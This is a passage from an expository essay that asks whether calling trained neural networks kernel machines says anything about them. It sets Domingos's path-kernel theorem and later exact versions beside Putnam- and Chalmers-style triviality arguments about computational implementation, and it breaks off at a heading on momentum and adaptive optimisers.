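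Using training inputs as the keys is still uninformative if there are enough of them. Suppose the two training inputs were (1, 0) and (1, 1). With the values (2, −2) and (1, 3), the memory gives 0.5 × (2, −2) + 0.7 × (1, 3) = (1.7, 1.1) again. If the training inputs include d linearly independent vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then every matrix with d columns can be written as a memory with those inputs as its keys, even a matrix unrelated to the training labels.

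One could also ask that the coefficients in the sum come from training, as they do in a perceptron, an early kind of trainable classifier. Domingos treats the perceptron as a kernel machine with the dot product as its kernel. Its weights start at zero, and each time it misclassifies an example, it adds that example's input to the weights or subtracts it. The final weight vector is therefore a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by plus or minus the number of times the perceptron misclassified it. The dot product of the weights with a query is the same weighted sum of the dot products between the training inputs and the query. In the two-key example, by contrast, one finds the values by solving equations for a given matrix, however it was produced.

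Transformer attention calculates its weights differently. Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values* gives an example with the keys 2 and 5 and their values 10 and 20. For the query 4, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, so the output is about 19.5. Attention weights are always positive and sum to 1, as in kernel smoothing, whereas the scores in a linear layer can be negative or arbitrarily large.

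### Can a kernel machine reproduce kernel smoothing?

An exercise in Shalizi's *How Statistics and Machine Learning Came To Have Two Different Kinds of Kernel Methods* asks readers to prove that no kernel and fixed weights can reproduce kernel smoothing at every input. The kernel made from the function seems to contradict this, since that construction can reproduce any function.

The claim is correct if a single kernel has to work for every dataset, because datasets with one example and a nonzero label already force that kernel to be constant. (Each makes K(x, x₁) the same for every x, and since K is symmetric and x₁ could be any input, K is the same number everywhere.)

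The claim is false if we can choose the kernel after seeing the data. Let S be the smoother for the earlier dataset, which has the input 0 with label 1 and the input 1 with label 3. If the kernel is K(x, x′) = S(x)S(x′) and the machine stores only the input 0, with weight 1/S(0) = 1/1.76 ≈ 0.57, it returns S(x) for every query x. Each evaluation of this kernel runs the smoother twice, and each run uses both examples and both labels.

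There is also a less extreme choice, which leaves the labels out of the kernel. Let wᵢ(x) be the weight that the smoother gives to example i at the query x, and define

K(x, x′) = w₁(x)w₁(x′) + … + wₙ(x)wₙ(x′).

This is a dot product of features, so it is a kernel, and it can be calculated from the stored inputs alone. The smoother is S(x) = Σᵢ yᵢwᵢ(x), so a kernel machine with weights aⱼ reproduces it if Σⱼ aⱼwᵢ(xⱼ) = yᵢ for every i. For a Gaussian smoother with distinct inputs, these equations have exactly one solution, because the Gaussian Gram matrix is invertible and dividing each of its rows by the row's total keeps it invertible. In the example, a₁ ≈ −2.08 and a₂ ≈ 6.08, and the machine returns 1.76 at 0 and 3.00 at 10, as the smoother does. If the labels change, only the weights aⱼ have to change.

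For Gaussian smoothing, then, the impossibility depends on choosing the kernel before knowing where the stored inputs are. People normally use kernel machines this way. As Courtois and colleagues describe it, someone usually picks K by hand to suit the kind of data, and then an algorithm sets the weights.

The table below lists what is fixed and what is free in each case. The first row is the ordinary kernel machine, with a kernel chosen in advance and n stored examples.

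| Case | Held fixed | Free | What the sum can equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel machine | Kernel and stored examples | One number per example, and a constant | Functions in a space of at most n + 1 dimensions |
| Kernel made from f | One stored example | Kernel, one weight and a constant | Every function |
| Weights that change with the query | One stored example x₁, and a kernel for which K(x, x₁) is never 0 | A weight for every query | Every function |
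| Lookup table | Kernel (1 for identical inputs, 0 otherwise), with every input in store | One number per input | Every function on a finite domain |
| Linear layer | Dot product as the measure of similarity | Keys and values | Every linear function |
| Smoother, kernel chosen before the data | One kernel for all datasets | Weights | Not the smoother for every dataset |
| Gaussian smoother, kernel chosen after the stored inputs | Stored inputs and their labels | Kernel and weights | The smoother for that dataset |

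## The triviality argument and its model in the philosophy of computation

Any function is a kernel machine if one may build the kernel from the function. Philosophers of computation have argued since the 1980s about a similar freedom. To say that a physical object computes something, one has to match its physical states to steps of the computation. If any matching is allowed, a rock seems to compute everything that a laptop does.

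### The simple mapping account

Computer scientists describe computations with abstract machines. One of the simplest is the finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one. A traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red behaves like an automaton with three states. An automaton is a mathematical object, so philosophers need an account of what a physical object must be like to implement it, meaning to carry out its computation.

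The most straightforward answer is the simple mapping account, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith named. In Curtis-Trudel's version, from *Computation in Context*, a physical system implements an automaton if and only if one can sort the system's detailed physical states into types, and match the types with the automaton's states, so that the physical changes mirror the formal ones. If the automaton goes from state m₁ to state m₂, then a system in the type matched with m₁ must next go into the type matched with m₂.

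The matching of physical states to symbols affects what a device computes. Suppose an electronic gate outputs 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, and OR if the assignment is reversed.

The account puts no restriction on materials, so a human, a Martian and a robot could all run the same program. Schweizer (2019) describes this attraction in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*. The account also makes no reference to anyone's beliefs or interests. This matters because cognitive scientists hope to explain minds by the computations that brains implement, and the explanation would be circular if implementing a computation depended on what some mind thought (Sprevak, 2012, *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*).

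### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offers a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers quotes the construction, which divides seven minutes into seven intervals. A four-minute version is enough to show how it works.

An automaton has two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other. If it starts in A, it runs A, B, A, B. A rock looks unchanging between 12:00 and 12:04, but its complete physical state includes the motion of every particle in it. Putnam assumes that this state never repeats, because gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks are always reaching the rock. Let r₁ be the collection of complete states the rock passes through in the first minute, r₂ the collection for the second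 minute, and so on up to r₄.

We then define a physical state a as "r₁ or r₃" and a physical state b as "r₂ or r₄". Over the four minutes, the rock is in a, then b, then a, then b. If we match a with A and b with B, the rock's changes mirror the automaton's. The same four minutes also work for other automata. If an automaton runs C, D, E, C, we group r₁ with r₄ and leave r₂ and r₃ on their own. The assumption that states never repeat guarantees that no grouping contradicts itself. If the rock were in the same complete state at moments in both the first and second minutes, that state would have to count as both A and B.

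Scientists and engineers often treat many different physical arrangements as one state, so a state such as "r₁ or r₃" can't be ruled out just because it looks contrived. Sprevak gives the example of a computer, where quite different electrical signals in different places count as the same state. Chalmers doesn't object that such states are unnatural, because he knows of no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support the objection. Nelson Goodman and David Lewis faced the same difficulty for properties in general.

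John Searle made a less formal version of the argument, claiming that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, but Sprevak points out that a sceptic can fairly ask Searle to show that the pattern exists. Jack Copeland supplied a proof in 1996. According to Schweizer, Copeland observed that Max Newman had used essentially the same result against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Newman argued that any collection with enough members can be given any structure, so someone who says only that the world has a certain structure says little more than how many things it contains.

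Curtis-Trudel sets out the underlying technique. Suppose a system has as many types of physical state as an automaton has states. We can pair them off in any way and say that one physical type "leads to" another whenever their partners in the automaton do. The two structures then match perfectly because one is a copy of the other. But the system's physics may not bring about the copied relation, and many critics object to the argument for this reason.

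### From computing everything to computing nothing in particular

Putnam and Searle conclude that computational descriptions of physical systems are empty. Curtis-Trudel divides their reasoning into two steps: the claim that every sufficiently complex physical system implements every computation, called unlimited pancomputationalism, and the inference that computational descriptions are therefore trivial. The claim depends on the simple mapping account and on how many physical states things have. Whether triviality follows from it depends on what we want computational descriptions for.

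Suppose an engineer wants to predict how a robot will cross an obstacle course and learns that it implements a certain path-finding program. If everything computes everything, the robot also implements programs that would choose other paths, so the engineer can't use the program to predict its path. Whichever path the robot takes, it implements some program that would have chosen that path, so explaining its past behaviour by a program it implements can never fail.

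Triviality also undermines explanations of why a system behaves in one way and not another. One might say that a laptop takes time proportional to n² to sort n numbers because it uses selection sort, whereas merge sort would take time proportional to n log n. But if the laptop implements every computation, it also implements merge sort, so the explanation fails. This kind of explanation works only if there are computations that the system doesn't perform.

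### Transitions that did not happen

Most philosophers who reject Putnam's argument try to give a stricter account of implementation. Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to pass through the right states. He requires that the system would go into a state matched with B if it were in a state matched with A, however it had reached that state. If a passing lorry had shaken the rock at 12:01, its particles might have ended up in a state matched with neither A nor B.

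Most automata also have states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose an automaton's rule is that A and B lead to each other, and so do C and D. A run that starts in A never reaches C or D, so Putnam's construction matches nothing in the rock with them. The rock therefore reproduces only a trace of the automaton, the list of states in one run, and many different automata share that trace. Others think a trace is enough to cause trouble. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) gives up Putnam's full claim and defends the weaker result that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run.

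Chalmers then shows that his requirement does not exclude enough. His example is a system that contains a clock, which is any part that reliably passes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays in whatever position someone sets. With the dial at 1, the successive clock readings count as A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, they count as C, D, C, D. If someone had turned the dial to 2, the system would have gone through C and D in the right order. Every transition has a physical counterpart, including the ones that did not happen, and the same method works for any automaton of this kind. As Sprevak remarks, one can always put a wristwatch inside an object, so few objects fail the test.

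Chalmers takes this to show that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because each can only follow a fixed path. When an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on what it receives. A clock can't reproduce that dependence, but a system that records all its inputs can. Each history of inputs leaves the system in a different physical state, which one can label with the state the automaton would have reached after the same history. With a dial and such a record, a system implements every automaton whose inputs and outputs match its own.

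Chalmers gives the example of two automata that output 0 for every input. One does nothing else, while the other first goes through a long computation to determine whether the input is prime. By this standard, the first automaton also implements the second if it is given a dial and a list of past inputs. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows.

Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have several components, like the squares of a noughts-and-crosses board. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must influence one another according to the automaton's rules. A system could fake this only if each region carried a record of what all the others had done. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. He concedes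 that such systems are logically possible, but rocks and walls do not work this way.

Sprevak argues that the appeal to separate regions is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because real machines can keep different items in the same place. Radio signals of different frequencies can share a region, and some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through the same tube of mercury. It is too lenient because one can choose several neighbouring regions of a rock, apply Putnam's construction to each, and count whatever crosses their borders as inputs and outputs. The second criticism is less secure, because Sprevak says that the construction is not hard to extend to transitions that did not happen but does not show how, and the tripling records give a reason to expect difficulty.

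Sprevak nevertheless thinks Chalmers is right that different elements of a computation should correspond to independent parts of the system. But it is hard to say what makes parts independent. If they are independent because we treat them that way, the account depends on our minds again. Sprevak would look to what the parts represent, although he admits that this raises further problems.

### Accepting that a bucket of water computes

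Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and accepts its consequences. The usual objection is that if a certain program makes a brain a mind, and a bucket of water also implements that program, then the bucket has a mind. Schweizer points out that this argument also assumes that anything that implements the right program has a mind. He rejects only that assumption.

He notes that other sciences manage without anything like it. Geologists have no simple condition sufficient for being a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for being a brain. Scientists begin with something to explain, such as people's ability to hold a conversation, and explain it with a computational description. He answers "Yes, and so what?" to someone who says that a bucket of water implements the program, because the bucket does nothing like holding a conversation.

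A useful description also has to meet demands that the simple mapping account does not impose. An engineer who describes a vending machine as an automaton requires the inputs to be actual coins, the outputs to be actual cans, and the states in between to correspond to the parts through which a coin causes a can to drop. A computational theory of the brain would have to agree with what neuroscientists know about the brain, and predict both the brain's next state and the person's next remark. Such a theory can be wrong, so it has content even if the word "implements" has none on its own.

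On Schweizer's view, there is no deep fact about which computation a system really performs. He accepts this, and says that computation is a description we project onto the world for our own purposes. Someone who wants computation to be what makes a thing a mind can't accept it, because of the circularity that Sprevak describes.

### Labels first

Curtis-Trudel also accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that everything computes everything, but he denies that this makes computational descriptions trivial. He borrows an example from Frege, in which the number of a pile of playing cards could be 52 or 1, depending on whether we are counting cards or packs. We could invent concepts that would give the pile almost any number, but nobody thinks counting is trivial, because once we know the question is about cards, only 52 is correct.

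On his view, a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups the physical states and assigns a formal state to each group. Putnam's construction uses a different scheme for every automaton. Once a scheme is fixed, whether a system implements an AND gate is an empirical question that one can answer with a voltmeter. Engineers have good reasons to prefer some schemes, since they design circuits around two stable voltages. Finding a good scheme for brains is part of the research.

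Curtis-Trudel says that even the rock supports predictions under a fixed labelling: if it is in state B now, it will be in state A next. This prediction is true only because Putnam chose the labels to fit what the rock actually did. Writing the labels down before noon would have required knowing in advance how every particle in the rock would move and everything that would disturb it. To know that label A belongs to the third minute, one also has to work out that the automaton is in A at its third step. A labelling scheme therefore gives a description content only if one can state the scheme without first consulting the behaviour being described. Curtis-Trudel partly allows for this when he recommends schemes that go on to make accurate predictions in new situations.

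### The argument about kernels

Chalmers, Sprevak, Schweizer and Curtis-Trudel write about rocks, brains and computers, not kernels. Applied to trained networks, the two steps that Curtis-Trudel distinguishes become an argument with two premises and two conclusions:

1. For every function that assigns a number to each input, there is a kernel that makes it a kernel machine.
2. A description that is true of every function tells us nothing about any particular function.
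3. So the statement that a trained network is a kernel machine tells us nothing about that network.
4. So it does not follow from that statement that the network only memorises its examples, or that it understands nothing.

The first premise is a theorem, which one can prove for any function f by using the kernel f(x)f(x′). The same proof works for a network with many outputs, such as a language model that scores every possible next word, because one can treat each output as a separate function.

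The examples need not have anything to do with training, because all the weight can go on any single input. A network trained on photographs of animals is a kernel machine over those photographs, but it is also a kernel machine over one photograph of a teapot that was not in its training set. If having this form proved that the network remembers the animals, it would also prove that the network remembers the teapot.

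The second premise needs more care, because a universal form may have informative details even though the existence of the form is not informative. For example, every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, so this tells us nothing special about 91, but knowing that 91 is 7 × 13 is informative. The comparison is imperfect because 91 has only one set of prime factors, whereas a function has a different expansion for every suitable kernel. The claim that a particular photograph has a weight of 0.3 in a network's answers therefore means little until one names the kernel.

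One might also object that if every function is a memory of examples, then a network is one too. This is consistent, but "memory" would then describe everything, including a program that tests whether numbers are prime by trial division. Domingos needs the word to contrast memorising examples with discovering new ways to represent the data. The second premise is best read as the claim that a description true of everything can't support a contrast.

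### Some kernel and this kernel

The argument is weakest in the move to the third line. "The network is a kernel machine" can mean that the network's function is a weighted sum over stored examples with some kernel, or that it is such a sum with a particular kernel that the speaker specifies. The first premise shows that the weaker claim is true of every function, but it does not show this for the stronger claim, just as the fact that everyone has a birthday does not show that everyone was born on the same day.

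Suppose someone says that a function with the values 0 and 1 at the stored inputs 0 and 1 is the two-centre Gaussian machine of the earlier table. That machine gives about 0.42 at the input 2, so a measured value of 2 there would refute the statement. But no measurement could refute the statement that the function is a sum over the stored inputs with some kernel or other.

However, naming the kernel is not enough to make the claim informative. The kernel f(x)f(x′) is specific, and almost no function other than f is a kernel machine with that kernel. Yet we can know that f is one without investigating f at all, because the kernel is built from f, much as Putnam chose his labels to fit the rock's history. To learn something from a match between a function and a kernel machine, we need a kernel that we can specify without using the function's outputs.

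Even if the kernel is chosen independently of f, saying that f is a kernel machine can be trivial. If every possible input is stored, a Gaussian kernel can match any function, so the statement excludes nothing. It gains content when fewer examples are stored than there are possible inputs, and the fewer are stored, the more functions it excludes.

Some kernels fall between these extremes because they are tailored to only part of the data. For example, the kernel that reproduces a Gaussian smoother depends on the stored inputs but not on their labels. Describing a function with such a kernel shows something about how the function depends on the labels, but less about how it depends on the inputs.

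The argument therefore succeeds against anyone who relies only on the existence of a kernel. If someone names a specific kernel, whether the argument succeeds depends on how they arrived at it and how many functions it excludes.

### From the form of a function to the way it works

The conclusion is only that nothing follows from the kernel form about whether a network memorises or understands. The network is therefore as likely to be a memoriser as it was before. Researchers who find that a model repeats long passages of its training text have evidence of memorisation that doesn't depend on any theorem about kernels.

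Schweizer's treatment of the bucket also suggests a more direct way to resist Domingos's conclusion. The inference from "the network is a kernel machine" to "the network only memorises and compares" needs the premise that whatever has the form of a kernel machine works by memorising and comparing. That premise fails for the program that tests numbers for primality by division. The function the program computes is a kernel machine that stores only the number 7, so the premise implies that the program works by remembering 7 and comparing other numbers with it. In fact the program divides, and it may contain no 7 at all.

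Someone could repair the premise by restricting it to kernels that meet some condition, much as Chalmers restricts the matching between physical states and automata. A natural condition is that each stored example should contribute something different to the answer. This excludes f(x)f(x′), because every stored example then repeats the same calculation. But it doesn't exclude the universal kernel that gives f(x) = x exactly from the stored input 1. If the input 0 is also stored, its example can contribute only a curve of a different shape. The machine gives that example a weight of 0 and still returns x, because the designer built the answer into the kernel. Like the clock and dial, this kernel meets the condition without being the kind of thing the condition was meant to pick out.

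### Where the comparison breaks down

The kernel corresponds to the mapping in Putnam's argument. Putnam claims that for every physical system and every automaton there is a mapping under which the system implements the automaton. The theorem is that for every function and every set of stored examples there is a kernel with which the function is a sum over those examples. Both matches depend on work done beforehand, since one must know the automaton's run to group the system's states and compute f to evaluate the kernel f(x)f(x′). Schweizer similarly remarks that observers who interpret the radiation of Searle's wall as sentences do the cognitive work themselves.

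The kernel theorem is more secure than Putnam's. It needs no assumption about physics and does not depend on a disputed account of implementation. Chalmers's main objection to Putnam, that his grouping covers only what the rock did in four minutes, does not apply to it either, because f(x)f(x₁)/f(x₁) equals f(x) for every possible query, whether or not anyone makes it. But the tailored formula gives no information about what a network would have computed after training on different examples.

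The theorem is also weaker than Putnam's. It shows only that a network's function and a kernel machine give the same outputs, whereas Putnam's is about a rock's inner states and the order in which they occur. Putnam's critics had to deny that those states were of the right kind, but a critic of Domingos can accept every theorem about kernels and still ask for evidence about the inside of the network.

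Kernels also have a mathematical advantage over mappings, because for a given kernel and given stored examples one can calculate exactly which functions the sums include. For mappings, philosophers disagree about how far a labelling scheme restricts what a system can count as computing, and Curtis-Trudel leaves the choice of scheme to the judgement of researchers in each field.

### Blockhead

Chalmers describes a machine like Blockhead, which looks up every reply, as a tree that lists an output for each series of inputs. Imagine a person who can hear any of 1,000 remarks at each turn, and suppose she would always give the same reply to the same series of remarks. There are about 10³⁰ possible series in conversations of up to ten remarks. A table that lists her reply to each of them computes the same function as she does. No one could build a table that large, which matters a great deal to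 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reply to arguments of this kind, but its size does not affect whether the two functions are the same.

Once we assign each reply a number, the table is also a kernel machine, as any complete lookup table is. Since the person computes the same function, her function is a kernel machine too, with the same kernel and stored examples. That doesn't make her a lookup table, because she may work out what each question means, while the table retrieves an entry that someone else had to work out beforehand.

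Blockhead is therefore a problem for both sides of the debate about networks. The person and the table have the same function, so nothing that depends on the function alone can tell them apart. Anyone who infers from the form of a network's function that it merely looks things up must conclude the same about the person, and anyone who infers from a network's sensible replies that it understands them must conclude the same about the table.

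Listing the states that a system passes through may not distinguish it from a lookup table. On Chalmers's account, a lookup table may implement every automaton with undivided states that has the same inputs and outputs. He is unsure only because a finite table eventually runs out. This is partly why he turns to automata with separate components, where one can ask which parts of the system act on which others.

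Sprevak makes a useful distinction between weakly equivalent machines, which compute the same function, and strongly equivalent machines, which also compute it by the same method. His example is a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a head that moves along a tape. One can translate it into an automaton of the kind Chalmers favours and get the same outputs. But the translation loses part of the method, because the Turing machine's tape holds the data and its head controls what happens to them, while in the automaton both are simply entries in one long list.

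Rewriting a network as a kernel machine establishes weak equivalence. An engineer running an ordinary kernel machine has a list of examples in the computer's memory, a step that compares the query with each example, and a step that adds the results. She can find and change any example in the list. In a network she finds layers of weights, and she has to study them to learn whether any part functions as a stored example or a comparison.

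Schweizer makes a similar complaint about neuroscience. The brain has a circuit that receives signals about how fast the eyes are moving and produces signals about where they are pointing. Mathematically this is integration, and researchers say the circuit computes an integral. But he argues that until they specify the steps by which the neurons get from speed to position, they have identified a function and not a computation.

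## Whether the argument reaches theorems about trained networks

The triviality argument succeeds when we can choose the kernel, or another part of the formula, to fit the function. The theorems about trained networks allow less choice because training determines many of the terms. For each theorem, we need to separate what training determines from what we can choose.

### Domingos's proof

Domingos considers gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, so that the parameters w₁, …, w_d change continuously. Let fₜ(x) be the network's output at x after training for time t. Let rᵢ(t), the error signal of example i, be the rate at which the loss on that example would fall if the output at xᵢ rose. When the loss is half the squared error, rᵢ(t) is the label minus the current output.

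The proof has three steps. The first applies the chain rule of calculus. Gradient descent changes each parameter at the rate

dwⱼ/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ(t) · ∂fₜ(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ,

so an example moves a parameter quickly when its error signal is large and its output is sensitive to that parameter. The output at a query x then changes at the rate

dfₜ(x)/dt = Σⱼ ∂fₜ(x)/∂wⱼ · dwⱼ/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ).

Here Kₜ(x, xᵢ) is the tangent kernel, the dot product of the network's gradients at x and xᵢ at time t.

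The second step adds up these changes from the start of training to its end at time T:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + C₁(x) + … + Cₙ(x), where Cᵢ(x) = ∫ rᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

Cᵢ(x) is the contribution of example i to the output at x. The integral mixes the error signal with the kernel, so the formula does not yet look like a kernel machine. The third step therefore multiplies and divides each contribution by the path kernel P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt. The quotient Cᵢ(x)/P(x, xᵢ) becomes the weight aᵢ, and P becomes the kernel.

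As in the earlier construction with query-dependent weights, any function that is never 0, such as a Gaussian, could replace P in this step. Domingos argues in his first remark that his weights still play a role like that of ordinary kernel machine weights, even though they depend on the query, because examples to which the loss was more sensitive during training get larger weights.

The model f(x) = wx + w²x²/2, with a single parameter w that starts at 0, shows how far this holds. We train it on one example, the input 1 with label 1.5, using half the squared error as the loss, and stop when w reaches 0.9. The table compares the weight from dividing by the path kernel with the weight from dividing by the Gaussian exp(−(x − 1)²).

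| Query x | Output | Path kernel P(x, 1) | Weight with path kernel | Weight with Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.18 | 0.47 | −0.39 | −1,459 |
| −1 | −0.495 | −0.52 | 0.94 | −27 |
| 1 | 1.305 | 2.04 | 0.64 | 1.305 |
| 2 | 3.42 | 5.60 | 0.61 | 9.30 |

In both cases the weight times the kernel equals the output. The weights with the path kernel vary much less, and three of them are sensible averages of the error signal, which falls from 1.5 to 0.195 during training. The weight at −2 is negative although the error signal never is. The tangent kernel between −2 and 1 is negative early in training and positive later, so the "average" counts some values of the error signal negatively and can fall outside the signal's range.

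Near x = −1.69 the path kernel is 0 while the output is about −0.36, so no weight makes the formula true there. This problem doesn't arise with a Gaussian kernel, which is never 0. The weights also depend on when training stops. If training continues, the output at x = 1 settles at 1.5, but the path kernel keeps growing because the gradient of the output does not vanish when the error does. The weight therefore shrinks towards 0 while the model hardly changes.

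The finished formula makes it easy to miss that the weights depend on the query. The blog post *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) reproduces the proof and describes its result as "exactly the form of a kernel machine" without mentioning this dependence.

### What the contributions depend on

The theorem's content is in the contributions Cᵢ(x). Once the architecture, starting parameters, examples and loss are fixed, training determines every contribution at every query, so we cannot divide the output among the examples however we like, as we could in the construction with freely chosen weights.

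However, the theorem puts no limit on the architecture, so every function can still be the result of training. Let h(x) be 1 if the whole number x is prime and 0 otherwise, and let the model be f(x) = w·h(x), with w starting at 0. Train it on the single input 7 with label 1. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 1, takes w from 0 to 1, and the trained model then classifies every whole number correctly. Its tangent kernel is h(x)h(x′), the same kernel, built from the function itself, that makes any function a kernel machine. With a suitable step size, the same method produces any function from training on one example where the function is not 0.

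Gradient descent can therefore produce any function, given a suitable model, so we can't infer what kind of function it is from the fact that gradient descent produced it. Domingos values architectures for the knowledge they build into the kernel, but this prime detector's architecture already contains all of its knowledge about primes.

The contributions also depend on earlier parameters that the finished network no longer has. Kₜ(x, xᵢ) compares the two inputs using the parameters at time t, so the finished network cannot be making that comparison when it answers a query. The final output equals the sum of the contributions whatever calculation the finished network uses, because the sum is a record of how the output reached its value.

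### Only the rate of change is exactly a kernel machine

At a single moment of training, the equation for dfₜ(x)/dt has the form of a kernel machine, because its weights rᵢ(t) do not depend on the query and Kₜ is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Courtois and colleagues conclude that the time derivative of the network is exactly a kernel machine, and that this applies to anything that learns by gradient descent.

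This statement has more content than the theorem about the finished network. The architecture and current parameters determine the kernel, so nobody can choose it to fit the answer. With n examples, the output can change at each moment only in directions that are weighted sums of the n functions Kₜ(·, xᵢ), which excludes almost every conceivable change. Over the whole of training, this limit disappears because the kernel changes from moment to moment and the directions accumulate.

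If the tangent kernel never changes, it can come outside the integral. Cᵢ(x) is then K(x, xᵢ) times a fixed weight, the total error signal, and the finished model is a kernel machine provided its starting output is constant. Courtois and colleagues consider linear regression, where the kernel is always the dot product of the inputs. They also extend Domingos's formula to steps of finite size, with an error that is at most proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes and is zero for linear regression.

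They then show that a network whose last layer is linear always belongs to the function space of its own current tangent kernel. The gradient at x includes the outputs of the last hidden layer, because those are the derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights. Multiplying these outputs by those weights and adding the last layer's bias gives the network's output. As a check, they trained a support vector machine on the gradients of a network that had learned to separate a disc of points from a surrounding circle. The support vector machine classified every point correctly, which was guaranteed because the network already did so and was one of the available solutions.

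The disc network can also be written as a kernel machine in a trivial way. It has 1,024 training points and only 151 parameters, so unless the gradients at those points are unusual, they span every direction the gradient can take. One can then solve for fixed weights that make the network a sum of its final tangent kernels over the training points. The same calculation works for an untrained network with random parameters, so the formula contains no information about learning, even though its kernel is standard and its weights do not depend on the query.

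### Learning to fill in shapes

To test whether networks merely interpolate between examples, Courtois and colleagues trained a U-Net, a common type of image network, to fill in shapes from their outlines, using 10,000 examples. A simple algorithm does this perfectly by scanning each row of the image from left to right and marking a point as inside the shape if it has crossed an odd number of outline pixels. The U-Net's answers overlapped the correct ones by 99.80% on shapes like those in training, and it also succeeded on some tricky new shapes. On a much more complicated shape the overlap fell to 51%, so the network had not learned the general algorithm.

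They also built a network for the one-dimensional version of the task, with an architecture that can carry out the algorithm exactly. They trained it on sequences of 128 entries containing ten 1s. When the layers were wide enough, it learned the correct algorithm, and its error on sequences with twenty 1s was about 10⁻⁷. Narrower versions could still represent the solution but learned it only when training started very close to it. Small changes to the architecture also prevented success.

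The authors take the failures as evidence for Domingos's view that "a network only learns based on similarity". The experiments show that gradient descent often misses a general rule that the network could represent, but they do not show that the theorem explains this. The U-Net was trained with an optimiser to which the formula did not apply, and its tangent kernel required too much computation to calculate. The authors also trained a small network by plain gradient descent to decide whether the middle of a sequence lies between two 1s. It got all 2,016 possible inputs right after seeing 1,024 examples. The formula covers this network, so a network can have the form that Domingos describes and still get every input right.

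They had less success reading the network's method from the kernel. They saw that the pairs of inputs with the highest similarity shared exactly one of their two 1s, but beyond that they found it very hard to tell how the network separated the classes.

### The exact path kernel

Bell and colleagues remove the two defects that keep Domingos's formula from being a kernel machine, its infinitely small steps and its query-dependent weights. In ordinary training, each step moves the parameters along a straight line from one setting to the next. The gradients at the training inputs, taken at the start of the step, determine its direction. The output at a query changes according to the query's gradient all along the line. So the change in output during one step is exactly

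ε Σᵢ rᵢ · (average gradient at x along the line) · (gradient at xᵢ at the start of the line),

where ε is the step size and the last two factors form a dot product.

This expression treats the query and the stored example differently, so it is not symmetric and therefore not a kernel. Bell and colleagues fix this by adding a flag to every input that marks whether it is a stored example. Flagged inputs use the gradient at the start of the step, and all others use the gradient at each point along the line. Because the flag is part of the input, the same rule computes the features of both the query and the stored example, and the result is a kernel. A trained model is then exactly a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step, provided its output before training is the same for every input. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting the last layer's weights to 0 before training.

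To combine these machines into one, Bell and colleagues need each example's weight to stay the same throughout training. The weights depend on error signals, which normally shrink as the network learns. For classifiers, they avoid this by treating the log-softmax, which converts scores into log probabilities, as the network's last layer. The usual loss is then minus the output for the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1.

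This construction puts the error signal in the kernel. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability p. The gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The factor 1 − p is the error signal, which usually belongs to the example's weight. Here it multiplies the gradient, so an example's features shrink to a hundredth of their size when p reaches 0.99. According to an appendix, the result fails if the log-softmax is counted as part of the loss, and it also fails for squared error. Counting the log-softmax as part of the network or the loss doesn't affect how the network learns or what it predicts, but it determines whether this construction gives a single kernel machine.

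Domingos's variant with every weight equal to −1 is not symmetric, because a query without a label lacks the error signal that a stored example has. Bell and colleagues reject a similar function from a 2021 paper by Chen and others because it is not symmetric. Their own function is symmetric because the log-softmax puts probabilities into the gradients of queries as well as stored examples.

Once the flag lets a kernel treat stored examples and queries as different kinds of input, requiring the kernel to be symmetric and positive semidefinite doesn't restrict which functions of the query it can produce for each stored example. For any functions C₁(x), …, Cₙ(x), we can give the stored example xᵢ a list of n features that are all 0 except for a 1 in place i, and give a query x the features C₁(x), …, Cₙ(x). The dot product of the two lists is Cᵢ(x), so a kernel machine with every weight equal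 to 1 outputs the sum of the functions. This would work for squared error too.

Bell and colleagues' own kernel is far less arbitrary, because its features are gradients that anyone with the training record can compute. For a small network that sorted data points into three classes, it reproduced the network's outputs to within machine precision. For a network that reads handwritten digits, a close match required about 200 points along each training step. Using a single point, which corresponds to earlier approximations, gave visible errors.

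Their kernel also does not behave like a measure of similarity to training examples. Its values do not track ordinary distance from the query, and in most directions they grow as the query moves away from the training data. Uncertainty estimates based on the kernel decreased far away from the data, where a system that answered by finding similar examples should be less certain.

Even the exact formula depends on a choice of route between two parameter settings. Bell and colleagues point out that changing one parameter at a time, instead of following a straight line, also gives a kernel machine with the same outputs. The route can change how much credit each example receives. Suppose the output at some query is the product uv of two parameters, and one training step moves both from 0 to 1. Example A causes the change in u and example B the change in v. Along the straight line, each contributes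 ½. If u changes first, A contributes 0 and B contributes 1, and if v changes first, the credit is reversed. The total is always 1. The differences between routes shrink as the steps get smaller, but real training uses steps of finite size.

### Momentum and adaptive optimisers

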